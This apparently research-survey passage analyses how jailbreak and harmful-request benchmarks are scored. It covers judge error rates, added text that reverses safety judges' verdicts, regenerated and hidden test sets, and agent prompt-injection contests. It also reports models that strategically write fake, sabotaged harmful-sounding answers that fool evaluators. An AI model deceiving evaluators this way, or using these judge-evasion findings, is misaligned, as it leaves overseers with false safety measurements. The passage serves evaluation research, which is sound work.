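Mu's September 2026 comparison tested six judges on 730 labeled answers from two datasets. JADES's verdicts matched the human labels most often on both, at 92.3% and 95.2%, followed by StrongREJECT's rubric at 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges that broke the decision into parts did better than those that gave a single prompted verdict. JADES's developers built one of the datasets, which may have favored their definition of success, but JADES also led on the other, which came from JailMeter's developers. Only 73 of the 330 answers in the JailMeter dataset were successes, so a judge that labeled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time.

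HarmBench's classifier appears in several of these audits, and its accuracy varies with the answers.

| Audit | Answers labeled | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 596 from the classifier's own validation set | 90% |
| Mu | 400 from five attacks, refusals included | 88% |
| Eiras and colleagues | 100, half of them harmful | 83% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Repeated plain requests, flagged answers only, half of them harmful | 45% (Llama), 58% (Gemma) |

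Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the classifier's precision, as Schwinn and colleagues do. This works only if the precision was measured on answers with a similar success rate. In Gao's data, 45% of the answers were harmful, and the classifier wrongly counted about 16% of the others as harmful. Against a strong defense with a true ASR of 5%, the same error rates would produce a reported ASR of 20%. Multiplying by Gao's precision of 0.835 would lower that only to 17%, more than three times the true rate, because the classifier's precision would be only about 24% at such a low success rate.

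### Changes of style that fool a judge

In *Know Thy Judge* (third row of the table), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges respond to an answer's content or its presentation. They took 100 labeled answers from JailbreakBench's data, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news or stories. A human annotator who labeled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, they kept the answers as they were and added text that didn't change whether the answers were harmful.

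| Judge | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Missed when told as a story | Missed with the worst added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 22% | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original answers but missed every harmful answer once the extra text was added. HarmBench's classifier was the least affected in this test, but it missed 94% of harmful answers when the researchers made the added text much longer. Each figure is based on 50 answers, so small differences mean little. Three of the four judges were released after JailbreakBench's data and may have been trained on it, which would raise their scores on the original answers.

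Gao ran a similar test using only harmful answers that each judge had caught. Harmless additions reversed 57% to 100% of the prompted models' verdicts and 3.4% of those from HarmBench's classifier. But the classifier was less robust to an automated attack with access to its parameters, which reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered answers and, after resolving five disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful. In two of those disagreements, an opening refusal had also misled one of the annotators.

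Deliberate tampering probably matters less for benchmark scores than the changes in style that come with an attack. Some attacks ask for fiction, and some models apologize before they comply. A judge that gives lower scores because of either will understate the success of these attacks compared with others and make the model look safer than it is.

### Two judges on the same answers

Beyer and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's small trained judge with HarmBench's classifier on 5,269,564 answers from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap varied, so it could change rankings, which a constant gap would not. It reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, and differed considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral model.

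This comparison had no human labels. Beyer and colleagues argue that when two judges disagree, at least one must also disagree with people, which is true if those people share a single definition of success. But part of the gap may come from answers in which a model tried to comply and gave nothing useful, which HarmBench counts as successes and StrongREJECT doesn't. Either way, a study using one of these two judges can rank two models differently from a study using the other.

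Biroli did collect labels in the work on repeated tries. IBM's Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of four million answers from a small Qwen model, while HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3% of the same answers. A blind check of 500 answers covered every combination of the two classifiers' verdicts and left out 37 unclear cases. The last column scales the results of this check up to all four million answers.

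| Flagged by | Answers | Harmful, of those labeled | Estimated harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Granite only, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 | 60 |
| Granite only, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 | 20,300 |
| HarmBench only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,000 |

Granite's flags were correct 14% of the time, compared with 79% for HarmBench's and 88% where both agreed. Biroli reports that Granite caught 85% of the harmful answers and HarmBench's classifier 30%, but those shares leave out harmful answers that neither judge flagged. The last row suggests that these far outnumbered the rest. If they are included, Granite caught about 17% and HarmBench's classifier about 6%. These estimates depend on three answers out of 96, and the true number of harmful answers in the last row could be from about 40,000 to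 340,000.

By the same estimate, about 3.7% of all the answers were harmful, close to the 4.4% that Granite flagged. Most of the answers Granite flagged were not harmful, but its total was nearly right because these false alarms happened to roughly offset the harmful answers it missed. Agreement between a judge's overall rate and a human one is therefore weak evidence that the judge works.

Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers to the 20 hardest requests, and nearly all of its flags on those requests were false. At that rate, 100 independent tries produce at least one false success 76% of the time. The break that Biroli found in the success curve at roughly 100 tries under this judge therefore mostly reflects the judge's mistakes on these requests.

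A false-positive rate measured in one study may not apply in another. HarmBench's classifier wrongly counted 22% of failed attacks as successes in the data that Eiras and colleagues used and 16% in Gao's, but fewer than 0.1% in Biroli's. This is probably because plain refusals, which the classifier rarely mistakes for successes, made up a much larger share of Biroli's failures. Correcting an attack success rate therefore requires error rates measured on answers by the same model under the same attack.

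### False answers that sound harmful

All of these audits depend on people recognizing a harmful answer when they read one. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, describe models for which that is doubtful. When asked for something harmful, these models sometimes don't refuse but write an answer that sounds harmful and contains subtle errors that make it useless. The tendency to do this varied unpredictably, even within one family of models, and more capable models were better at it.

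The fake answers fooled every output-based judge that Panfilov and colleagues tested. An attack can then score well against a model that gave no real help, and the model looks less safe than it is.

Human labelers may not separate working procedures from sabotaged ones. Those without expert knowledge can't tell the difference, and some labeling rules don't require them to. Schwinn and colleagues told their labelers to count incorrect information as harmful if it showed an intention to comply. Under that rule, a convincing fake counts as a success even though the model didn't intend to comply.

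Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the fakes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity instead of its output. They validated the probes on tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness. Probes require access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. They can instead include some requests with checkable answers, since a fake will fail the check.

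### Checking by hand and with several judges

Beyer and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a new attack or defense to check about 100 judged answers by hand. This takes a few hours and would expose a problem as large as the one Schwinn and colleagues found. If only 22 of 100 flagged answers are harmful, the reported attack success rate is far too high, even allowing for the 8-point margin of error. But the check is too small to confirm a lead of a few points over a competing method.

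A small random check also can't show that a judge is reliable enough for attacks that make many tries per request. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 failed answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which over 100 independent tries would produce a false success on 97% of requests. For such attacks, it is better to read each request's flagged answers until a real success turns up or none are left. On a list of 100 requests, this often takes little more work than a random check, and it removes the false positives instead of estimating them.

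Which answers people label matters as much as how many. A random sample of 100 answers from a well-defended model might contain only five real successes, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. Labeling only flagged answers measures the judge's precision but not its misses. Biroli's approach measures both by sampling each combination of verdicts, including answers that no judge flagged. However, the unflagged group is so large that it needs many more than 96 labels.

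*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, is a good model for a small check. An annotator labeled 250 answers from the four conditions of one experiment, sampled more heavily near the judge's cutoff, where its verdicts are least certain. The judge and the annotator agreed on 80% of them. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have raised the attack success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another. The order of the main results stayed the same, but errors of this size could have reversed a difference of up to about 10 points between those two conditions.

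Using several judges is easy, and Beyer and colleagues recommend it. A result that holds under both HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's judge is more believable than one that holds under only one of them. But judges make some of the same mistakes. In the data from Schwinn and colleagues, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some behaviors, and when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time. Requiring two judges to agree also discards real successes. Both judges flagged only about 3% of the harmful answers, according to the estimate from Biroli's labels.

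Chouldechova and colleagues want papers to report a judge's error rates separately for each target model and attack, which few do. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, come close by reporting rates for each model and type of harm. Under a strict definition of success, their judge matched 89.0% of 600 human labels. It counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes.

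The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of harm. If the judge's overall error rates applied to every jailbreak, one with a true success rate of 90% would score about 69% and would not count as universal. A jailbreak would need a true rate of about 98% to reach the threshold, so the leaderboard probably lists too few universal jailbreaks.

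## Benchmarks that are regenerated over time

Better judges make scores more accurate, but developers can still train on a public benchmark, and it still leaves out the same harms. Some groups therefore replace a benchmark's items from time to time. Three recent systems do this for harmful requests, and their results can be compared with those from older, fixed benchmarks. Scores and rankings often changed a lot, but most of the change seems to come from harder prompts, new topics or a different judge. Very little of it can be traced to familiarity with the old items.

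### Four ways to renew a list

One way to regenerate a benchmark is to add new items on a schedule. LiveBench, a general test of language models, gets new problems every month from sources such as recent programming and mathematics competitions, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). Harmful requests have no such source, so people have to write them or generate them with a model.

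Another way to regenerate a benchmark is to reword its old items. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) describe two toolkits that paraphrase questions or change their format and length, but object that this changes how a question is phrased and not what it tests. A benchmark's maintainers can also add categories as laws change, or keep the harmful behaviors and use newer models to choose new attack prompts for them.

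| What changes | Problem it can reduce | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Items, from the same source | Contamination and test-set reuse | Coverage |
| Wording of old items | Memorized sentences | The underlying requests |
| Categories | Poor coverage | Most of the older categories |
| Attack prompts | Outdated attacks | The underlying requests |

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that refreshed datasets are often useful only briefly, because they soon end up in developers' training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) adds that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a test set is uncontaminated, since new items can repeat the substance of old ones.

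### Choosing attack prompts with four small models

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, start from HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors. They run four published attacks on four small "development models" and pool all the resulting prompts. Under their greediest selection rule, they keep the 500 prompts that broke the most development models. Under another, they go through the behaviors in turn so that none is left out. They then send the 500 prompts, unchanged, to models that were not used to build the benchmark. To update the benchmark, they rerun the process with newer models or attacks.

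The table gives results for ten such models. The last column shows how many of the 45 pairs of models have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap.

| Benchmark | Mean ASR | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 34 |
| WildJailbreaks, a fixed set of attack prompts | 63.2% | 39 |
| Random prompts from the pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| Greedy selection | 81.8% | 32 |
| Selection behavior by behavior | 73.3% | 38 |

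The new prompts target the same behaviors as HarmBench, so the rise from 18.4% to 81.8% is not evidence that models had overfitted to those behaviors. The random prompts reach 53.1%, so the attacks account for about 35 points of the rise and the selection for the other 29, and both make the test harder. The fixed WildJailbreaks set is a fairer comparison because it also consists of attack prompts, and the gain in that comparison is 19 points.

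A harder benchmark isn't always more informative. The greedy selection distinguished between slightly fewer models than plain HarmBench did, because most of its prompts succeeded against most models. It also left out 45 of the 200 behaviors.

In a wider test, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 60% on all 13 models. Those 13 left out a model from the main comparison that was protected by Circuit Breakers, on which the ASR was 7%. Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% against the same defense with an adaptive attack. A regenerated benchmark is still a fixed set of attacks, so a low ASR on it doesn't show that a defense is secure.

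Zhang and colleagues also regenerated the benchmark without any of the original prompts and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Four of the 45 pairs were reversed between the two rankings, which gives a τ of 0.82. The paper doesn't report how either ranking compares with HarmBench's own, so it is unclear whether someone using HarmBench would have chosen a different model.

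A second version of the benchmark is built from attacks that take several messages. To check its judge, three human experts labeled 100 conversations, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 98. The paper reports no similar check that the attack prompts still ask for the original behavior. Some of its published examples ask only for a general overview of the subject, which is milder than the original request. The judge is given the original request and should reject a mild answer, but whether it does depends on how strict it is.

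### Following changes in the law

AIR-BENCH 2024 sorts harmful requests into 314 narrow categories drawn from government and company policies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) introduces a pipeline to keep it current. A program searches 16 sources of legislation and AI policy, such as Congress.gov, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini extracts clauses about concrete harms. The model then matches each clause to an existing category or proposes a new one. People review the clauses and the proposed changes. The first update added 21 categories based on 31 clauses, 17 of them from the United States. The new subjects include the theft of AI models' parameters.

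The pipeline also replaces the old prompts. GPT-5.4-mini writes eight candidate prompts per category, each in the style of a different invented person, and a larger model critiques the drafts. Five go into the benchmark. The pipeline adds versions altered by one simple attack and translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

Naphade and colleagues tested 14 models on the old prompts and the new English ones, using the same judge. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. The average score was 0.06 lower on the new prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions, but they did so on the new one only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The average for the other 12 models fell by 0.07. The table shows some of these 12, with ranks calculated from the published scores.

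| Model | Old prompts | New prompts | Rank among the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1st, still 1st |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 2nd to 7th |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 5th to 8th |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 6th to 10th |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 8th to 4th |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 9th to 5th |

Of the 66 pairs among the 12 models, 15 changed order, which gives a τ of 0.55. Many of these reversals could be due to chance, because the models were only 0.01 or 0.02 apart and the margin of error on the new prompts is about 0.04. The falls for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are much too large to be chance.

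The new categories can't explain those two falls, because they make up only 21 of 335 items. If Kimi K2 had scored zero on all of them and 0.81 on the rest, its overall score would still have been 0.76.

The remaining explanations for the lower scores are that the new prompts are harder or that some models had learned from the old ones. Llama 3 8B serves as a control because Meta released it in April 2024, before AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared that July, so it is very unlikely to have trained on the old prompts. It still lost 0.09, so the new prompts are probably harder. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost about 0.10 more than Llama did, which could mean they had learned from the old prompts. But Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also came out after the old benchmark, and they lost only 0.02 each. With a single control model, these results are only weak evidence that Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 were familiar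 with the old prompts.

Naphade and colleagues point out that the largest drops in score were among the more compliant models, but that description fits the new scores better than the old ones. Kimi K2 was the second safest of the 12 models on the old prompts, and models that lose many points will naturally rank near the bottom on the new ones.

Human checks of the prompts themselves are optional, and the paper doesn't report how often reviewers rejected a prompt or disagreed about one. Some of the categories are also debatable as tests of refusal, because they follow the law, and what governments worry about is not quite the same as what a model is supposed to refuse. For example, seven of the 12 models scored 0.10 or less on advice in heavily regulated industries, but their developers may want them to answer such questions.

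The translations improve coverage. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. An English-only test would have missed most of that weakness.

### Generating new items within the scope of old tests

SSP-Bench, from September 2026, covers harmful requests, hallucination (made-up facts), overrefusal and privacy. For harmful requests, a language model reads reports of real incidents involving AI and writes prompts based on them, and the pipeline also produces altered versions. Automatic checks remove prompts that are off topic or badly written. Three small models, called the steering panel, then answer the prompts, and the generator uses their results to identify subjects that are too easy. Eight rounds produced 4,656 candidates. A second panel of models answered these, and a program selected 1,768, favoring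 prompts that were hard, prompts that models disagreed on, and prompts that differed from each other and from the old items.

Deniz and colleagues then tested 24 models that were in neither panel and compared the results with aiXamine, a fixed leaderboard from the same institute. The last column shows how well separately generated versions of the new benchmark agree with one another.

| Test | Models with a higher score on new items | τ, old and new | τ, new versions |
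|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8 of 24 | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 24 of 24 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Overrefusal | 23 of 24 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the fixed leaderboard's safety ranking appears unrelated to the new one. Deniz and colleagues show that this is mostly because the old score averages two kinds of test that cancel out. Seven of its nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and their average agrees fairly well with the new ranking (τ = 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.84). The other two run a content filter over the model's output, and they correlate negatively with the new results.

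Much of the cancellation comes from one family of models. Alibaba's five Qwen 3.5 models have the five lowest old scores, all between 85% and 87%, but score about 99% on the new prompts, which moves them to third through seventh place. The τ calculated from the published ranks is −0.10 for all 24 models and about 0.26 without these five. (The published −0.02 seems to cover only 20 models.) Deniz and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models refuse so much that the filters have little output to flag. That is a puzzling explanation for a low score, because an answer with nothing to flag should pass.

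Even the τ of 0.67 is well below the 0.93 between separately generated versions, so models rank differently on the new prompts than on the old refusal tests. Familiarity with the old tests could be part of the reason, but the new prompts also cover other subjects, and each old test had its own judge.

The other two rows, hallucination and overrefusal, are evidence against familiarity as the main influence. If models had memorized the old items, they should do worse on new ones, but nearly all the models did better. The new items must be easier, even though the pipeline was designed to control their difficulty.

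How far safety scores fell on harmful requests is also uncertain. Llama 3.3 70B went from 93.8% safe answers on the old leaderboard to 51.7% on the new prompts, but a second judge, Llama Guard 4, rated 86.3% of its answers to the new prompts as safe. The main judge's scores also conflict within the paper. Llama 3.3 70B scores 51.7% in the main results but 26.3% in the comparison of judges, and Gemma 3 27B scores 85.5% and 13.5% respectively. The rankings may still hold, but the differences in scores need an explanation.

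SSP-Bench has the most thorough human check of the three systems. Two annotators labeled 200 of its safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5% of them. Both also called 198 of 200 overrefusal prompts harmless. Deniz and colleagues infer that at most about 2.5% of the safety labels are wrong, but two annotators can also agree that a supposedly harmful prompt is safe. Chance-corrected agreement (κ) on the safety prompts was 0.85, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 57% of them by chance. That is possible only if no label covered more than about three quarters of the prompts, so at least about a quarter were labeled borderline or safe. One published example from the safety set asks for gentle, inoffensive comedy about wedding traditions. Such prompts probably raise scores, because a helpful answer to them counts as safe.

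### When models choose or write the prompts

A benchmark made of prompts that broke certain models can be unfair to those models and their relatives. Suppose two models each give out a soup recipe for 200 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of those prompts work on both. The models are equally safe, but on a benchmark made of the 200 prompts that broke the first model, its ASR is 100% and the other's is 25%. A close relative of the first model would also do badly. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this problem in language-understanding tests. Removing the items that one model got right could change the ranking of other models and make the test unfairly hard for those built on the same pretrained model.

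The newer systems reduce this risk by using several models for selection and testing on others. Zhang and colleagues also removed the Llama or Gemma family from their development models and rebuilt the benchmark. The ASR of the four related models they report fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points. We would expect a fall if the selection had been biased against these models, but this one is tiny. Three of the four had an ASR of at least 90% and the fourth was at 7%, so the test might have missed a bias that matters more for models with intermediate ASRs.

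Deniz and colleagues replaced their three small steering models with three much stronger ones and got almost the same ranking (τ = 0.93), about as close as the rankings from two ordinary reruns. However, the three stronger models were also among the 24 tested. Leaving them out made no difference for hallucination, but they report no such check for harmful requests.

Selection can also concentrate a judge's mistakes. In a pool of 5,000 soup prompts, 400 might get a recipe from every development model, while another 100 always get a story about soup that the judge mistakes for a recipe. Those 100 are 2% of the pool but 20% of a benchmark made from the 500 most successful prompts. Repeating the selection with the same judge would pick the same kind of prompt again. Reading a sample of the answers to the selected prompts before publishing the benchmark would reveal the problem.

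Prompts written by a language model reflect that model's usual patterns. AdvBench became repetitive partly because a language model extended it from a few examples. The invented writers in AIR-BENCH Live are meant to prevent such repetition. For SSP-Bench, Deniz and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embedding of each safety prompt and its nearest neighbor in another run. The average was 0.59, far below the level of near-duplicates. But embeddings mostly capture meaning, so this measure can miss a tone or framing shared by prompts on different subjects.

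Developers could also overfit to a benchmark's generator if it is public. A developer could use it to produce thousands of prompts and train a model to refuse them. The next official release would contain none of those prompts, so a search for shared text would find nothing, but the model would already have been trained on prompts in the same style.

### Comparing scores from different dates

If a model scores 80% on the spring version of a benchmark and its successor scores 75% on the autumn version, the successor may be less safe or the autumn items may be harder. Designers of school and psychological tests have the same problem. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends their solution, which is to keep some *anchor items* the same in every version and use them to put all scores on one scale.

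A simple statistical model, the Rasch model, shows how this works. It gives the probability that a model with safety level θ answers an item of difficulty b safely as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Unequal drops in score on new items don't prove that a model overfit to the old ones. If every new item is one unit harder on the log-odds scale, a model that answered 80% of the old items safely will answer about 60% of the new ones safely, and a model that scored 95% will fall to about 87%, even if neither memorized anything. In AIR-BENCH Live, however, Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 while Grok 4.3 fell only from 0.74 to 0.72, and a uniform increase in difficulty would not produce that pattern.

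Because the anchor items don't change, the benchmark's maintainers can calculate b for the new items on the old scale. There must be enough anchors, since with 100 items the margin of error around an ASR of 20% is about 8 percentage points. As with any fixed list, developers may also train on the anchors, which would make newer models look safer on them than they are and new items seem harder than they are. Maintainers can limit this by keeping the anchors secret or retiring some in each round.

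Researchers can also compare versions of a benchmark by running an unchanged model on each one. Anyone can store an open model and run it on every new version of the benchmark, so a change in its score reflects the change in items. This doesn't work as well for commercial models, which providers may update without notice or withdraw.

Replacing a benchmark's judge can change scores more than replacing its prompts. In the SSP-Bench comparison, the two judges ranked models similarly, but one rated 75% of answers safe on average and the other 96%. A benchmark that switched from the first to the second would seem to show a large improvement in safety. Scoring one round of stored answers with both judges would show how much of the change came from the switch. AIR-BENCH Live keeps the old judging instructions for its older categories, which helps comparison but preserves any mistakes in them.

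Beyer and colleagues propose that new safety datasets release fresh held-out sets regularly, such as every quarter. They also want fixed, separate splits for training and testing defenses, so that developers can legitimately train on part of the data. The number of requests needed depends on how small a change the sets should detect. Detecting a rise in attack success rate from 5% to 10% would take about 430 independent requests per release, or about 1,700 a year with quarterly releases. That is a lot to write by hand, but a single version of SSP-Bench contains about as many generated safety prompts.

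Quarterly releases would also let researchers measure familiarity directly, by comparing a model's score on the last set published before its training ended with its score on the next one. They could correct for any difference in difficulty between the two sets by testing a stored older model on both. For this to work, the writers would have to follow the same procedure each time and keep each set private until its release.

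## Hidden test sets, contests and developers' own tests

A new set of requests can reveal overfitting to older ones only while developers haven't seen it, so some testers keep their requests secret and run the tests themselves. Others invite the public to attack a model, so that nobody knows the prompts in advance. Developers also have private test sets that nobody outside the company can read. All three methods can find weaknesses that a public list misses, but the results are harder for outsiders to check.

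### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate is a safety test run by MLCommons, a nonprofit that brings together companies and universities. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version with 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories of harm. Three suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it to grade systems.

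As in Kaggle's contests, the random split makes the two sets about equally hard, so a model whose developer has never used the practice prompts should score about the same on both.

Ghosh and colleagues say that anyone can download 10% of the practice set and that the rest is available on request, while MLCommons now describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public. Either way, developers can get the prompts, and only the license forbids training on them.

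MLCommons also keeps its judge secret. A developer who had the judge could put it in front of a model as a filter and get a perfect score. For the same reason, developers can't run the official test whenever they like, and MLCommons can ban those who train a model to refuse the tested topics selectively. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test needs. MLCommons holds some back to swap into the official set, and plans to compare scores on old and new prompts.

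In a checklist published with the first version, MLCommons said it did not search the internet for leaked prompts. It also hadn't added canaries, which are unique pieces of text that help reveal whether a model has trained on the data around them.

### What a comparison of the two scores would show

Comparing a system's unsafe rates on the official and practice sets would measure overfitting almost directly, but no such comparison seems to be public. MLCommons publishes grades on the official test for named English and French systems, but its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which covers a trial version in Chinese, anonymizes the systems.

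The grades are too coarse for this purpose. The top grade requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, but the others depend on how a system compares with a reference system. A system is "Good" if its unsafe rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. If the reference rate is 4%, a system with an unsafe rate of 2.5% on the practice set and 5.5% on the official set would be "Good" on both, although its rate was more than twice as high on the official set.

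The actual rates would be precise enough to compare two sets of prompts. For a system with an unsafe rate of about 5%, the margin of error on the difference between two sets of 12,000 prompts is about 0.6 percentage points overall and about 1.9 points within one category. With only 1,200 practice prompts, outsiders could still detect a difference of 1.3 points. These figures assume independent prompts, so the real margins are somewhat larger.

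A gap between the practice and official sets could also come from the judge. MLCommons trained parts of it on answers to the practice prompts, so it may judge those answers more accurately than answers to the official prompts. The first version of OLMo, which MLCommons already tests, could serve as a control because it is an older model whose training data anyone can search. If OLMo showed the same gap, familiarity with the practice prompts would be an unlikely cause.

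A model could overfit to AILuminate without showing a gap in scores between the sets. Suppliers were allowed to write several variants of one prompt, and a random draw puts some of them in each set, as it does with AdvBench's near-duplicates. Comparing scores between the sets would therefore detect memorized prompts but miss much of what a model had learned about the suppliers' style.

### Hidden attacks on public requests

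In AILuminate's prompts, the user asks directly or uses a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons has a separate test for attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Carsten Maple and colleagues, reported the first full results in October 2026. They sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then in versions altered by 11 published attack methods. The attacks raised the average unsafe rate from 11.08% to 18.65%.

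Here the attacks are secret, but all 264 requests come from the AILuminate practice set, which is not secret, so a developer may have trained on them. Maple and colleagues intend to switch to the official set. They chose the attacks' settings using about 15 separate requests, which avoids tuning the attacks on the requests used for scoring.

They were less successful at separating the models used to develop the attacks from those used for testing. They had used one of the eight test models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help write the prompts for one attack, and it was one of three models on which they chose the settings for all the attacks. They calculate that dropping that attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade, but the calculation doesn't cover the settings of the other ten. This matters because Qwen is one of only three of the eight with 31 billion parameters or fewer, and those three account for all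 of the average increase. Their unsafe rates rose by about 21 points on average, which implies an average change of about zero for the five larger models.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), had found that safety fell under jailbreak attempts for every model tested on AILuminate. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the altered requests, the judge may have failed to interpret the answers, or the models may have detected the style of a jailbreak and refused. If the last explanation is right, the models would probably also refuse harmless requests altered by the same attacks, which researchers could test.

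The judge is a bigger problem. On 859 answers labeled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag 37.9% of a model's answers even if all of them were safe. The benchmark's average unsafe rates are far below that, so the error rates can't apply to its answers as a whole. The labeled answers probably included a smaller share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

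The judge's error rates on the benchmark's answers are therefore unknown, and they may differ with and without an attack. If the judge wrongly flagged 11% of safe answers to plain requests and 19% of safe answers to altered ones, the benchmark would show nearly the same increase even if all eight models were perfectly safe. That is an extreme case, but Maple and colleagues say that answers to attacks are harder to judge and warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise. Labeling a few hundred of the benchmark's own answers, sampled separately from those with and without an attack, would show how much of the increase is real.

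### Public attack contests

In a contest, people attack live models and adjust their attacks based on the responses. The best-documented contests test AI agents, which can use tools and act for a user, rather than plain chat models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 unnamed models break their rules in 44 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest on the same platform, which tested 13 models against planted instructions.

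| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Other success rate | 12.7% of sessions | 12.8% of submissions |

The two rates for each contest differ by a factor of about four because they count different things. In the later contest, participants could read an agent's answer before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted the promising ones, so the 12.8% rate among submissions overstates how often an attack works. The 3.2% rate among all attempts may understate it, because nobody judged the attempts that participants didn't submit.

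Contest results are good evidence that a model can fail. In the 2025 contest, participants made every model fail on every type of behavior tested. Contest results are weaker evidence about which model is safest, because participants decide what to try. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in only 5.7%. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable at those rates, but participants use planted instructions in half of their sessions with the first model and a tenth of their sessions with the second, and direct requests in the rest. Attacks would succeed in 16.4% of sessions with the first model and 7.8% with the second.

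The organizers added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, after participants had practiced for weeks, and they note that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it. In the later contest, ten of the 13 models ran without extended reasoning and three ran with it, which can also change the ranking.

Replaying the same attacks on every model avoids most of these problems. Gray Swan and its partners selected 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 contest and ran them on 19 models. With a single attack, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most models were close to 100%, so the scores barely distinguished them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Those two results are the most convincing because neither model was in the contest, so nobody had selected the attacks for working on them. The organizers plan to keep the leaderboard private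 and refresh it from later contests. They also plan to publish test cases, which will become another fixed list that developers can train on.

No one seems to have tested whether contests rank models in the same order as AdvBench, HarmBench or the other lists. The tasks are so different that the rankings might differ even if both were measured perfectly. The fairest comparison would run the same model versions on the lists and use only the contest's direct attempts to get prohibited content, which succeeded in 4.8% of sessions.

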